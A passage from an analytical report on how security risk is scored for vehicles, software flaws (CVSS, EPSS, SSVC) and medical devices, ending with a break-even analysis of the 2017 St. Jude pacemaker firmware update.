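The current vehicle standard still doesn't separate discovering an attack from repeating it. Breier and Hou calculated how this affects ratings of attacks on chips without special protection. One of their attacks uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip accept unauthorised software. The first attacker scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Someone repeating the attack scores 11 (high) if she owns the car, 15 (medium) if she works in a garage, and 21 (low) if she has to tamper with someone else's car unnoticed. The same attack can receive any of the four ratings, depending on which attacker the assessors have in mind. The points are the researchers' estimates, based on published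 attacks, and other assessors might choose differently.

They recommend rating for the follower, unless there is evidence that each new unit needs the research again. Our gateway attack might then need a week (1), proficient skills (3), public information (0), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total halves to 9, feasibility becomes high, and the risk value rises from 3 to 4. Rating for the follower seems the better default for a product that will be on sale or on the road for many years after somebody publishes the method.

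New research can lower the score for a first attacker too. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* compares two attackers who try to interfere with a vehicle without setting off its detection system. One needs the manufacturer's confidential design data. The other uses a method that doesn't need the data, which lowers the score by 13 points and raises the attack's feasibility from low to high. A feasibility rating made before that method appeared would now be too low, because it assumed that an attacker needed the confidential data.

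### How well the ratings hold up

We know of no study that measured how often independent teams agreed when scoring the same attacks, or that compared feasibility ratings with later attacks on vehicles. Such studies may exist, but published criticism of the method doesn't rely on them.

Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who report from experience in the car industry that the method gives inconsistent results which often don't reflect reality. Analysts interpret the window of opportunity, in particular, very differently. Kamtam and colleagues found that this factor fails to distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and they estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgement. These reports suggest that raters are likely to disagree, but they don't measure by how much.

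A study of how well raters agree would be fairly quick, since a dozen teams could rate the same ten attacks in a few days. Checking ratings against real attacks is harder because so many attacks go unrecorded. Smart-card evaluators have done more than the car industry to reduce disagreement, by setting price limits for equipment and defining expertise at length. Those rules should make raters more consistent, but they can't show that attacks with low scores happen more often.

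Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on car components, which give some indirect evidence about attackers' choices. Seven used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four attacked a cryptographic calculation (some did both). This fits the idea that attackers take the easier route into a device. But ten cases are few, and the attackers were researchers who published their results. The pattern also concerns how people attack a component once they have chosen it, not which one they choose.

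Attack potential is easier to justify in that narrower use. If one route to a key needs no more time, skill, knowledge, access or equipment than another, and does at least as much damage, it is the more serious threat. Breier and Hou say that it "dominates" the other. An open debug port dominates a laboratory attack on the same key, so the manufacturer should close the port first. This conclusion doesn't depend on how many points a month of the attacker's time is worth, or on a guess about how often attacks will happen.

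### What the law requires, and the next edition

UN Regulation 155, which NCC Group (2025) dates to June 2020, requires car makers to have a cybersecurity management system and to carry out a risk assessment for the vehicle. Without these, a vehicle model can't get type approval, the official clearance it needs. An annex lists threats the assessment must consider, including the extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development and tampering with electronic hardware. Breier and Hou argue that a manufacturer contradicts the regulation if it rules out all such attacks because they need physical access. Yet two of the three example methods in ISO/SAE 21434 automatically give these attacks the lowest feasibility rating.

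ISO (2021) published the first edition of ISO/SAE 21434 in August 2021, and it is still current. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the international working group, says in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that work on the second edition was due to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The consultancy Omnex (2026) expects publication in the second quarter of 2029.

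A separate specification on assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility" will arrive sooner. DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026) is its July 2026 draft. GlobalPlatform (2025) defines targeted attack feasibility as the rating a component should have once its protections are in place. For example, a manufacturer could require a rating of "low" from a supplier and ask for evidence that the part achieves it. The score is better suited to setting design targets like this than to forecasting.

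The second edition will draw on that specification. Krzeszewski says it is also planned to include more guidance and at least two worked examples of risk assessment, which might help raters give more similar scores. He doesn't list separate scores for finding and repeating an attack, but his list covers only the major themes.

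## Software vulnerability scores tested against recorded attacks

Software security teams also score weaknesses without knowing who will attack, but they have evidence that car makers lack. Security companies' sensors on networks and computers around the world record attempts to use particular software flaws, so researchers can check a flaw's score against whether attackers later used it.

Every publicly reported flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so a score can be matched to attacks on the same flaw. There are now more than 318,000 CVE numbers, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. No organisation can fix every flaw in its software at once, and many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10, to decide which to fix first. FIRST, an American non-profit, owns CVSS.

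### How CVSS produces a score

Under version 3.1, an assessor answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. Seven of the answers carry these weights:

| Question | Weights |
|---|---|
| Where does the attacker have to be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85, nearby network 0.62, on the machine 0.55, physically present 0.20 |
| How complex is the attack? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| What privileges does the attacker need first? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
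| Does another person have to do something? | No 0.85, yes 0.62 |
| How much harm to confidentiality, to integrity and to availability? (three questions) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The first four answers give exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker can use the flaw, whether or not anyone will try. The last three give the impact. The eighth question, called scope, asks whether the harm spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. If it doesn't, the formulas are

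$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI,$$

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)],$$

where the letters stand for the weights in the order of the table. The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the harm does spread, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives a different impact formula and multiplies the sum by 1.08.

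Suppose a flaw in a mail server lets anyone on the internet take it over completely, without a password and without anyone clicking on anything. Then

$$8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 3.89,$$

$$6.42 \times (1 - 0.44^3) = 5.87.$$

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 4.0 to 6.9 as medium. If the attacker had to touch the server, exploitability would fall to 0.91 and the score to 6.8.

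The formula adds exploitability and impact instead of multiplying them, so a serious impact keeps the score up however hard the attack is. If each of the first four questions had the answer least favourable to the attacker, the mail-server flaw's exploitability would be only 0.12, but the flaw would still score 6.0. By contrast, a failure that almost never happens adds almost nothing to the pump company's expected loss.

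The constants come from expert opinion. CVSS's maintainers had no "ground truth" to base their measurements on, so they relied on the judgement of incident responders (NIST, 2022). NIST's own evaluation tested how well the equations represent that judgement and did not test them against attacks.

Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), FIRST sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups, then ranked the groups by having experts compare examples from different groups and judge which were worse. An assessor now looks up the score for a flaw's group and adjusts it for the flaw's position within the group.

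Six sets of rules determine a flaw's group. The first set, which Debian reproduces in its CVSS software, gives the top level to flaws that an attacker can use over the network without privileges or anyone else's involvement. Flaws that meet only some of these conditions go to the middle level, unless the attacker needs physical access. Our mail-server flaw is in the top level. Version 4.0 also uses the worst-case value for anything the assessor leaves blank, including the threat. A flaw that no one has attacked therefore gets the same score as one under attack, until someone enters evidence about the threat. The new method makes the experts' ranking explicit but still doesn't use attack records to set the scores.

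### High scores and recorded attacks

In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) tested the scores with a method from medicine. Doctors used this method in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer, by comparing patients who had the disease with similar people who didn't. Allodi and Massacci treated exploitation as the disease and a high CVSS score as the suspected risk factor.

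*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013), a preliminary version of the study, describes the data. The US National Vulnerability Database supplied scores for 49,599 flaws. The security company Symantec had recorded attacks using 1,277 flaws. Another list covered 8,122 flaws for which someone had published demonstration code, and a fourth covered 114 flaws in "exploit kits", the ready-made attack tools that criminals sell to each other. The researchers drew random samples of flaws with the same technical characteristics as those in Symantec's records and compared how often attackers had used the high-scoring and low-scoring ones.

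The published study concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. Published demonstration code was a significantly better guide, and fixing flaws that appeared on the black market reduced risk the most. In the 2013 version, using the score alone reduced risk by 3%, while also considering demonstration code or black-market sales reduced it by up to 60%. The final paper revised these figures but ranked the approaches in the same order. In the 2013 data, about three quarters of the flaws in exploit kits also appeared in Symantec's records, compared with 4% of flaws that had demonstration code but were not in the kits, and 2% of the rest.

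Symantec's records also have gaps. They show what the company's products detected but not the number of attacks, and they exclude direct attacks by individual hackers on chosen companies. The finding therefore applies to the mass-market attacks that most organisations face, and provides little evidence about attacks by a spy agency on a single target.

### Better than chance, but not by much

The raw counts suggest that the scores contain some information about attacks, despite the description "equivalent to random." Three measures that later researchers adopted make the counts easier to interpret. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule tells a team to fix. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the team fixes. Efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that went to exploited flaws. A team that fixed half of all flaws at random would expect 50% coverage.

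We calculated the first two rows below from the 2013 counts. The others are from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025) and *Performance* (covering January to May 2026).

| Data | Fix every flaw scoring | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allodi and Massacci, 2013 | 6 or more | 56.2% | 78.7% | 3.6% |
| Allodi and Massacci, 2013 | 9 or more | 14.2% | 47.9% | 8.7% |
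| Empirical Security, 2025 | 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Empirical Security, 2026 | 7 or more | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| Empirical Security, 2026 | 9 or more | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

In the 2026 data, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more fixes about one and a half times as many exploited flaws as fixing the same number at random. With a cut-off of 9, the ratio is nearly three to one. These figures have barely changed in more than a decade, although the sensors and the version of CVSS have changed.

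The case-control result differs because it compares flaws with similar technical characteristics. Attackers favour flaws that give them full control over the network, and such flaws also score highly, so matching the samples leaves much less for the score to explain. Matching on characteristics that also go into the score makes the test harder for CVSS. A security team chooses from the whole list without matching, so the raw figures are the better guide to what it would gain from using the score. Even on those figures, with a cut-off of 7, about 19 out of 20 fixes go to flaws that nobody was seen attacking in the following month.

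### How far assessors agree

A score can also fail because two people answer the questions differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*; a similar study is still needed for attack potential for cars. They asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four of eight flaws, and looked at three of the questions that experienced assessors often argue about.

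One flaw was an example of stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs in the browser of anyone who visits. In the official examples, visiting the page counts as an action by another person, and 58% of participants agreed. One participant compared people's answers about scope to coin tosses. Participants split about 60 to 40 on that question for every flaw the researchers tested, and agreement was barely above zero on the researchers' scale.

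These answers can change which flaws get fixed. By our calculation, a flaw of this type that needs no privileges and does limited harm to confidentiality and integrity scores 6.1 with the official answers. It would score 5.4 if an assessor said that the harm doesn't spread, and 7.2 if an assessor said that it does spread and that visiting a page isn't an action. A company that fixes everything from 7 upwards would fix the flaw this month only if it scored 7.2.

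Participants also scored the same flaws inconsistently over time. Nine months later, 59 of them rescored two of their original flaws, along with two new ones, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 moved to a different category.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The researchers picked questions they expected to cause problems, so average agreement across all eight questions may be higher than the study found. But the researchers used some of the most common kinds of flaw, and most participants said they often rate similar ones. Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which found that 38% of ratings fell into a different severity category from the official database's.

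### The reply that CVSS measures severity

FIRST's response to the comparison with attack records is that CVSS was never meant to predict attacks. Its *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* describes the base score as the severity of a flaw's intrinsic characteristics, assuming a reasonable worst case. The accompanying user guide, copied in *Understanding CVSS v3.1*, recommends a fuller risk assessment that also considers exposure and threat. A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a server is severe even if hardly anyone runs that server. The training organisation SANS similarly notes that an unexploited flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

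This is a fair defence of the score, but not of the policies based on it. Allodi and Massacci accepted that CVSS was not designed to measure risk. They tested the practice, encouraged by US government guidance, of using base scores to help decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. In Wunder and colleagues' later survey, 59% of participants still used CVSS to set priorities and 56% used it in risk assessments.

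The defence also doesn't show that CVSS measures severity well. Showing that would require records of how much damage each exploited flaw did, which attack sensors don't collect. Some critics doubt that CVSS measures severity well in particular fields, such as medical devices, where its questions leave out harm to patients.

### Forecasting exploitation with EPSS

Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST hosts the project, and the company Empirical Security runs the model. Jay Jacobs, a co-founder of Empirical Security, helped create EPSS.

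The first version, from 2019, had 16 variables so that people could run it in a spreadsheet. Version 3 had around 1,500, including the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, words in its description, mentions online, published attack code and the CVSS answers. So the CVSS answers do help to predict attacks when a model weights them by how well they predicted past attacks.

The developers take everything known about each flaw on a given day and then check which flaws attackers tried to use over the following 30 days, as recorded by the sensors. They use machine learning to find which combinations of facts tended to come before an attempt. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on version 3, reports that the developers trained that version on 6.4 million observed attempts. A final step, calibration, adjusts the output so that it can serve as a probability. If 1,000 flaws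 each have a score of 0.10, about 100 of them should show attempts within the month. If only 20 do, the scores are too high, and the developers can see this once the month ends.

Empirical Security compared EPSS version 4 with CVSS at roughly equal coverage. Out of every 1,000 published flaws, a team that fixes everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more fixes 507, of which about 30 are exploited. A team using EPSS fixes 60, of which about 28 are exploited. Efficiency, the share of fixed flaws that are exploited, is 6% with CVSS and 47% with EPSS.

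The current version, version 5, went live on 15 June 2026. Its developers report a single measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above the others. Guessing would score about 0.025 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. The developers didn't publish effort and coverage for version 5, so the comparison with CVSS above is the latest we have found. If the ranking has improved as much as they report, the model's advantage over CVSS should now be larger than in that comparison.

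These results come from a company that sells related products, and outsiders can't reproduce them. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its code. However, anyone can download each day's scores and later compare them with their own attack records. A moderate bias in the data also wouldn't close the gap between 6% and 47%.

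### Flaws that attackers have already used

A simpler approach is to list the flaws that attackers are known to have used, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has done since 2021 in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The catalogue records past exploitation, while EPSS estimates how likely exploitation is in the next 30 days (Bissett, 2026, *EOL Risk Score vs EPSS vs CISA KEV*). A defender who finds a listed flaw in her system knows without a forecast that attackers are able and willing to use it.

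But a flaw's absence from the list proves little, because CISA can only list what someone has noticed and reported. NIST's *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025) proposes a way to estimate what the lists have missed. Its metric combines a flaw's past EPSS scores into a probability that attackers have already been observed using it. In simplified form, suppose a flaw had a 5% score in each of twelve successive 30-day periods. The chance that at least one of those forecasts came true is

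$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{12} \approx 0.46.$$

If many flaws with high values are missing from a catalogue, the catalogue is probably incomplete. However, the calculation treats each month as independent. A flaw that attackers ignored for eleven months may well be of no use to them, in which case 46% is too high. The estimate also misses anything that EPSS misses. NIST presents it as a proposal, and it would need testing against exploitation data that companies hold.

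### A decision tree instead of a score

Some critics of CVSS wanted to drop the number altogether. In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, an organisation answers a short series of questions to reach a decision. In the version for organisations that run software, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or has published attack code, how exposed the system is, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how badly an attack would affect people and the organisation's work. The answers determine whether to defer the fix, schedule it as usual, bring it forward or act immediately.

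The decision for our mail-server flaw is to act immediately if criminals are already exploiting it, the server is open to the internet, the attack is easy to automate and a hospital depends on the server to coordinate emergencies. The fix can wait if nobody has written attack code, the server is on an isolated test network, the attack is hard to automate and a failure would hardly matter. A manager who disagrees can see which answer led to the decision, whereas someone looking at a score of 7.2 has to work back through the formula.

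The tree also uses evidence of exploitation directly and takes account of the organisation's own situation. Somebody still has to judge which combination of answers leads to which action. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4*, part of the SSVC documentation, models the groups in CVSS version 4.0 as decision tables too, so the two approaches are now more alike. Attack records could in principle show whether flaws that SSVC marks as urgent get exploited more often, but not whether the hospital was right to value its emergency coordination as highly as it did.

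### What EPSS misses

EPSS predicts the exploitation activity that sensors will detect. Its developers acknowledge in Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* that "no observed activity" means only that they saw none. The share of published flaws that are ever exploited is also unclear. Empirical Security (2026) puts it at about one in 40, but also counts more than 19,000 known exploited flaws among some 318,000, which is about one in 17. The two figures may rest on different definitions or periods. The definition behind an EPSS score matters to anyone who multiplies the score by a sum of money.

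Sensors are best at detecting attacks on many targets at once. *Day 9｜EPSS* (蔡小靚, 2026) compares EPSS scores for seven flaws, including one in Juniper network equipment that scores only 1.7% although it is in CISA's catalogue. Attackers need access to the device to exploit this flaw, and have used it in only a few targeted attacks. The low score may still be correct, because a flaw that was exploited last year can be unlikely to be exploited next month. But it should not reassure an organisation that interests a foreign intelligence service.

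EPSS also can't score a flaw before someone publishes it. The security company VulnCheck found signs of exploitation on or before the day of publication for about 23% of the exploited flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. An EPSS score for these flaws would come too late to prevent the first attack.

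EPSS learns from past attacks, which are a fairly good guide to future ones. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. Version 3 of EPSS still became slightly less accurate over its two years in use. Attackers might also shift to flaws with low scores if enough defenders used EPSS to decide what to patch, much as NIST expects attackers to move to less protected targets.

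Scores can jump when a new version of the scoring model is released, even if attackers have done nothing new. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 replaced version 4. Empirical Security's *EPSS* describes a similar shift between versions 3 and 4, which it attributes to new kinds of exploitation data. A company with a rule such as "fix everything above 1%" has to recheck that rule with each new version.

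Finally, a score of 90% means that somebody will probably try to use the flaw somewhere, not that any particular organisation will probably be attacked. Cyentia found that fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reached more than 10% of organisations. EPSS doesn't take account of a company's firewall or of what an attack would cost it, and the sensors count attempts whether or not they succeed. A company can use the score in place of NIST's adjective for the likelihood that an attack starts, but it still has to estimate the chance that an attack reaches it and does harm.

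### Whether AI has changed the results

VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 don't show the surge in attacks that some people expected as AI systems became much better at finding software flaws. Researchers had used AI to help find 1,061 of the published flaws, and attackers had exploited 14 of these, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's AI models to find flaws, had reported more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck could confirm that attackers had exploited one of them.

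With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. It may also rise, because many of these AI-discovered flaws are new and exploitation often takes months to appear. Among the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded, the median time from publication to the first evidence of exploitation was 80 days. Most of the Glasswing findings have no CVE number, so neither EPSS nor VulnCheck's count covers them.

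The same median was 120 days in 2025, so attackers may be getting faster. But the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%. The CVSS results for early 2026 are close to those for the year before, and version 5 of EPSS ranked flaws better on May 2026 data than the previous version. So as of mid-2026, AI had not visibly weakened the case for forecasting exploitation instead of relying on severity.

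VulnCheck's comparison is based on who found each flaw, and doesn't show whether attackers used AI to exploit it. An AI system that turns a published flaw into a working attack within hours would be useful to criminals even if a human found the flaw. If many criminals had such a system, we would expect more flaws to be attacked within a month of publication. VulnCheck counted roughly 200 such flaws in the first half of 2026, and that number had held steady while the number of published flaws grew.

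## Medical devices and the use of exploitability in place of probability

EPSS relies on sensors that monitor computer networks, which would probably not detect someone tampering with an implanted pacemaker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (3 February 2026), the FDA says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling, and directs manufacturers to assess exploitability instead. The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers have good reason to follow it, because since March 2023 the law has required them to submit cybersecurity information before they can sell most devices that connect to the internet.

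Matthew Hazelett, an FDA policy analyst, gave the reason in a webinar on an earlier edition, the *Final Guidance* (2023). He said these risks depend on a human actor, whom "traditional deterministic methods, such as probabilities" can't model. Calling probabilities deterministic is odd, because people use them when they can't determine what will happen. The claim is also too strong for software in general, since EPSS forecasts attacks from past data. It is more reasonable for an implant with no known attacks, although an assessor could still state a degree of belief that one will occur.

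### Two assessments of one device

Medical device manufacturers assess safety under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. The standard defines risk much as Guide 51 does, so manufacturers need a probability of harm. They can use tests and returned devices to estimate, for example, how often a pacemaker battery fails. For security, the FDA recommends a separate assessment that doesn't use probabilities.

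Two documents from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) connect the security and safety assessments. AAMI TIR57 describes a process for managing security risk and how that process and the safety process should inform each other. ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risk throughout a device's life, within the framework of ISO 14971.

Suppose a security team finds that anyone on a hospital's network can change the dose on an infusion pump. It tells the safety team, which judges that a wrong dose could kill. The security team proposes a password, but the safety team points out that a nurse who forgot it couldn't stop the pump in an emergency. The two teams agree to require the password only for changes made over the network. The FDA wants manufacturers to check whether security controls create safety risks like this one, and vice versa.

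Transferring security risks into the safety assessment is awkward because the safety team works with probabilities and the security team gives it an exploitability rating. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they do this, but doesn't prescribe a conversion.

### From a weakness to a decision

The assessment starts with a search for weaknesses. Designers list the ways an attacker could get into the device and state their assumptions, for instance that the attacker already controls the hospital network. After the device goes on sale, outside researchers and suppliers may report more weaknesses.

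The manufacturer then rates how exploitable each weakness is. Before sale, it can assume the worst case or justify a lower rating for the device's whole life. The FDA expects exploitability to rise with time, so if a hired tester can break in today, real attackers will probably find it easier later. For devices already in use, the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) suggests using CVSS or a similar scoring system.

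The next step is to assess how severely a patient could be harmed if someone exploits the weakness. The 2016 guidance offers a five-level scale from ISO 14971, which runs from "negligible" (temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death). Under the guidance, the loss of private data doesn't count as patient harm.

Finally, the manufacturer can plot exploitability against severity in a matrix and decide whether the risk is "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled". The FDA acknowledges that some cases fall in between but still expects manufacturers to choose one of the two. Manufacturers define their own process, so two companies could set different thresholds.

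In two of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer learns that its device has an open communication port. One device prevents software from being loaded remotely, so an attacker would need physical access, and the manufacturer rates the risk as controlled. The other device lacks this protection, so the risk is uncontrolled. In another example, a researcher finds a fixed password that would let a stranger reprogram an implant such as a pacemaker. The manufacturer knows of no attack and rates exploitability as only moderate, but the patient could die, so it treats the risk as uncontrolled and issues an emergency fix within 60 days.

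### Whether "likelihood of exploit" means something else

The 2016 guidance, which is still in use, tells manufacturers to evaluate the "likelihood of exploit". This appears to be what the 2026 guidance says manufacturers cannot quantify.

The two documents mostly use different words for the same procedure. In 2016, when the FDA explained how to carry out the evaluation, it switched to "exploitability" and recommended a vulnerability score because the probability of an exploit is often very hard to estimate. The 2026 guidance refers readers to this explanation.

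When data are missing, the 2016 guidance allows manufacturers to follow the usual practice in device safety and assume a reasonable worst case or set the probability to one. A manufacturer that sets every probability to one can rank the flaws in its devices only by severity, whereas rating exploitability lets it distinguish easy attacks from hard ones.

Under the 2016 guidance, if a manufacturer leaves an uncontrolled risk unfixed, the FDA may consider the device to have a "reasonable probability" of causing serious harm or death, and may take action against the company. The FDA then bases a claim about the probability of harm on a rating of how easy an attack would be, combined with its severity. The 2026 guidance gives no method for deriving a probability from these inputs.

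### The pacemaker update of 2017

On 29 August 2017 the FDA announced a firmware update for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought. The security company MedSec had found that a nearby attacker could bypass the pacemakers' authentication and send them commands. According to the FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2017), an attacker with commercially available equipment could drain the battery or change the pacing. The flaws affected 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, and the FDA knew of no patient who had been harmed.

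CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) provides the exploitability evidence. An attacker would need to be highly skilled and within radio range. Researchers had publicly demonstrated an attack, but nobody had published working code.

CISA listed three flaws, with CVSS scores of 7.5 for the faulty check, 5.3 for the battery drain and 3.1 for unencrypted patient data. The answers to the CVSS questions about exploitability are the same for all three. The scores differ only because CVSS also includes impact, which it measures on the device and its data. The battery drain is rated "medium", although it could kill a patient whose heart depends on the pacemaker. A manufacturer that used the full score as its exploitability rating would also count harm twice, since severity has its own axis in the FDA's matrix. MITRE,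 an American non-profit research organisation, has written a rubric for applying CVSS to medical devices, which the FDA accepted in 2020 as a tool for manufacturers. The rubric keeps the CVSS formula but adds questions about clinical use to help assessors choose their answers.

Installing the update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. The FDA gave failure rates from St. Jude's earlier updates:

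| Malfunction | Rate | Expected if all 465,000 devices got the update |
|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old software reloads | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

The doctor therefore had a measured rate, 0.003%, for the harm the fix might cause, but none for the harm it might prevent. Exploitability doesn't supply the missing rate. "High skill, within radio range, no public code" describes the attack equally well whether one person in the country wants to attack pacemaker patients or a thousand do, so the doctor can't compare it numerically with the 0.003% rate.

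### The attack probability at which the update breaks even

Let $q$ be the chance that the update disables the pacemaker, and $p$ the chance that an attacker harms the patient over the rest of the device's life if the doctor leaves it alone. Let $H_u$ and $H_a$ be the harm in each case. If the update stops every attack, it is worth installing when $p H_a$ exceeds $q H_u$, and it breaks even at

$$p^* = q \times \frac{H_u}{H_a}.$$

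If both kinds of harm are equally bad and we ignore the lesser malfunctions, $p^*$ is 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. That is 14 patients harmed by attackers among the 465,000, or two a year if the devices have seven years left on average.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A pacemaker that stops in a clinic, with a doctor and temporary pacing at hand, should do less harm than one that stops on a train. The failure rate is also less certain than it looks, because the FDA didn't say how many updates it was based on. If it was based on one failure in about 33,000 updates, the usual 95% interval would allow for as many as 78 disabled devices.

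| Assumption changed | Break-even chance per patient | Patients harmed by attackers, out of 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 33,000 | 14 |
| A failure in the clinic does a tenth of the harm | 1 in 330,000 | 1.4 |
| The update stops only half of the attacks | 1 in 17,000 | 28 |
| The update disables 78 devices | 1 in 6,000 | 78 |

The calculation also helps with individual patients. The update carries a one-time risk, but the risk of an attack recurs every year, so the longer a pacemaker will stay in use, the lower the yearly attack probability needed to justify the update. If an attack and a failed update would be equally harmful, that probability is one in 33,000 for a pacemaker due for replacement in a year and about one in 330,000 for one with ten years left. The FDA told doctors to consider the age of the device and how far the patient depends on pacing. Dependence affects the balance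 less than it seems to, because it makes both a failed update and an attack more harmful. It matters more to where the doctor should install the update, and the FDA suggested a facility with temporary pacing available.

Suppose the pacemakers had been in use for five years with no patient harmed. By the same calculation as for the site with no recorded attacks, this record rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.6 harmed patients a year. That is below the break-even rate of two a year, so the record seems to be a reason against the update.

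But the record is probably incomplete. The FDA warns that medical devices may be unable to detect an attack, and a drained battery would look like an ordinary fault. If doctors recognised only one attack in ten, the limit would rise to about six patients a year, well above break-even. The flaws also became public only in 2016, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, so attackers could not have read about them during most of the years without a recorded attack.

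Later experience with the update was reassuring but limited. Abbott's letter to doctors about a similar update for defibrillators, *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (Blunt, 2018), reports that about 0.62% of pacemaker updates had stopped partway, nearly four times the rate the FDA had quoted. Abbott's technical staff resolved every case, and the company had received no reports of serious harm. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate of complete failure was below 0.003% would take about 100,000 updates without one. The letter doesn't give the number of patients who had the update, and Abbott had earlier declined to tell reporters, according to Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*.

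### Why the FDA acts before anyone is harmed

The FDA wants manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. If exploitability tends to rise over a device's life, the safest time to fix a vulnerability is soon after its discovery, before attacks begin. The case for fixing vulnerabilities early is stronger for pacemakers because nobody can update them remotely. If someone published a working attack, hundreds of thousands of patients would need appointments at once, and some might die before they got one.

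The FDA also rewards manufacturers for acting before anyone is seriously harmed. They normally have to report a fix for an uncontrolled risk, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce this requirement if three conditions are met: nobody is known to have suffered serious harm, the company warns customers within 30 days and distributes a fix within 60, and it shares what it knows through an industry information-sharing group.

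Waiting has some value, because doctors learn from the first few thousand updates how often the update fails. The FDA allowed for waiting by advising doctors to discuss the update at the patient's next scheduled visit and decide case by case.

### The probability in the advice

That advice makes sense only if an attack in the next few months is unlikely. Critics can fairly say that it reintroduces an unwritten judgement of probability, as with the Norwegian agency's bollards.

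The FDA and Abbott also recommended against replacing the pacemakers, which narrows the range. Suppose, for illustration, that replacement surgery kills one patient in 1,000 and that a failed update would also be fatal. A doctor who installs the update but won't replace the pacemaker is then acting as if the chance of a fatal attack is between one in 33,000 and one in 1,000.

Abbott's 2018 advice on defibrillators involves a similar judgement. Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018) reports that the FDA recommended the update for all eligible patients. But the update also warned patients of a battery fault that could kill them without any attacker, so the firmer advice doesn't show that the FDA thought attacks more likely. Some older models couldn't take the update. Permanently switching off their radio would keep attackers out but also end home monitoring by radio. Blunt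 advised against this for most patients because monitoring improves survival, in effect judging that attacks would harm fewer patients than the loss of monitoring would.

A break-even figure requires less than a forecast, which matters because the FDA could object that manufacturers would invent any forecasts it demanded. A doctor who disagrees with the figure can also say which assumption she would change. In 2017 CISA told doctors to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of the update, but Fox Business reported that most of them had little experience of judging the risk of an attack.

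## Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence in US homeland security

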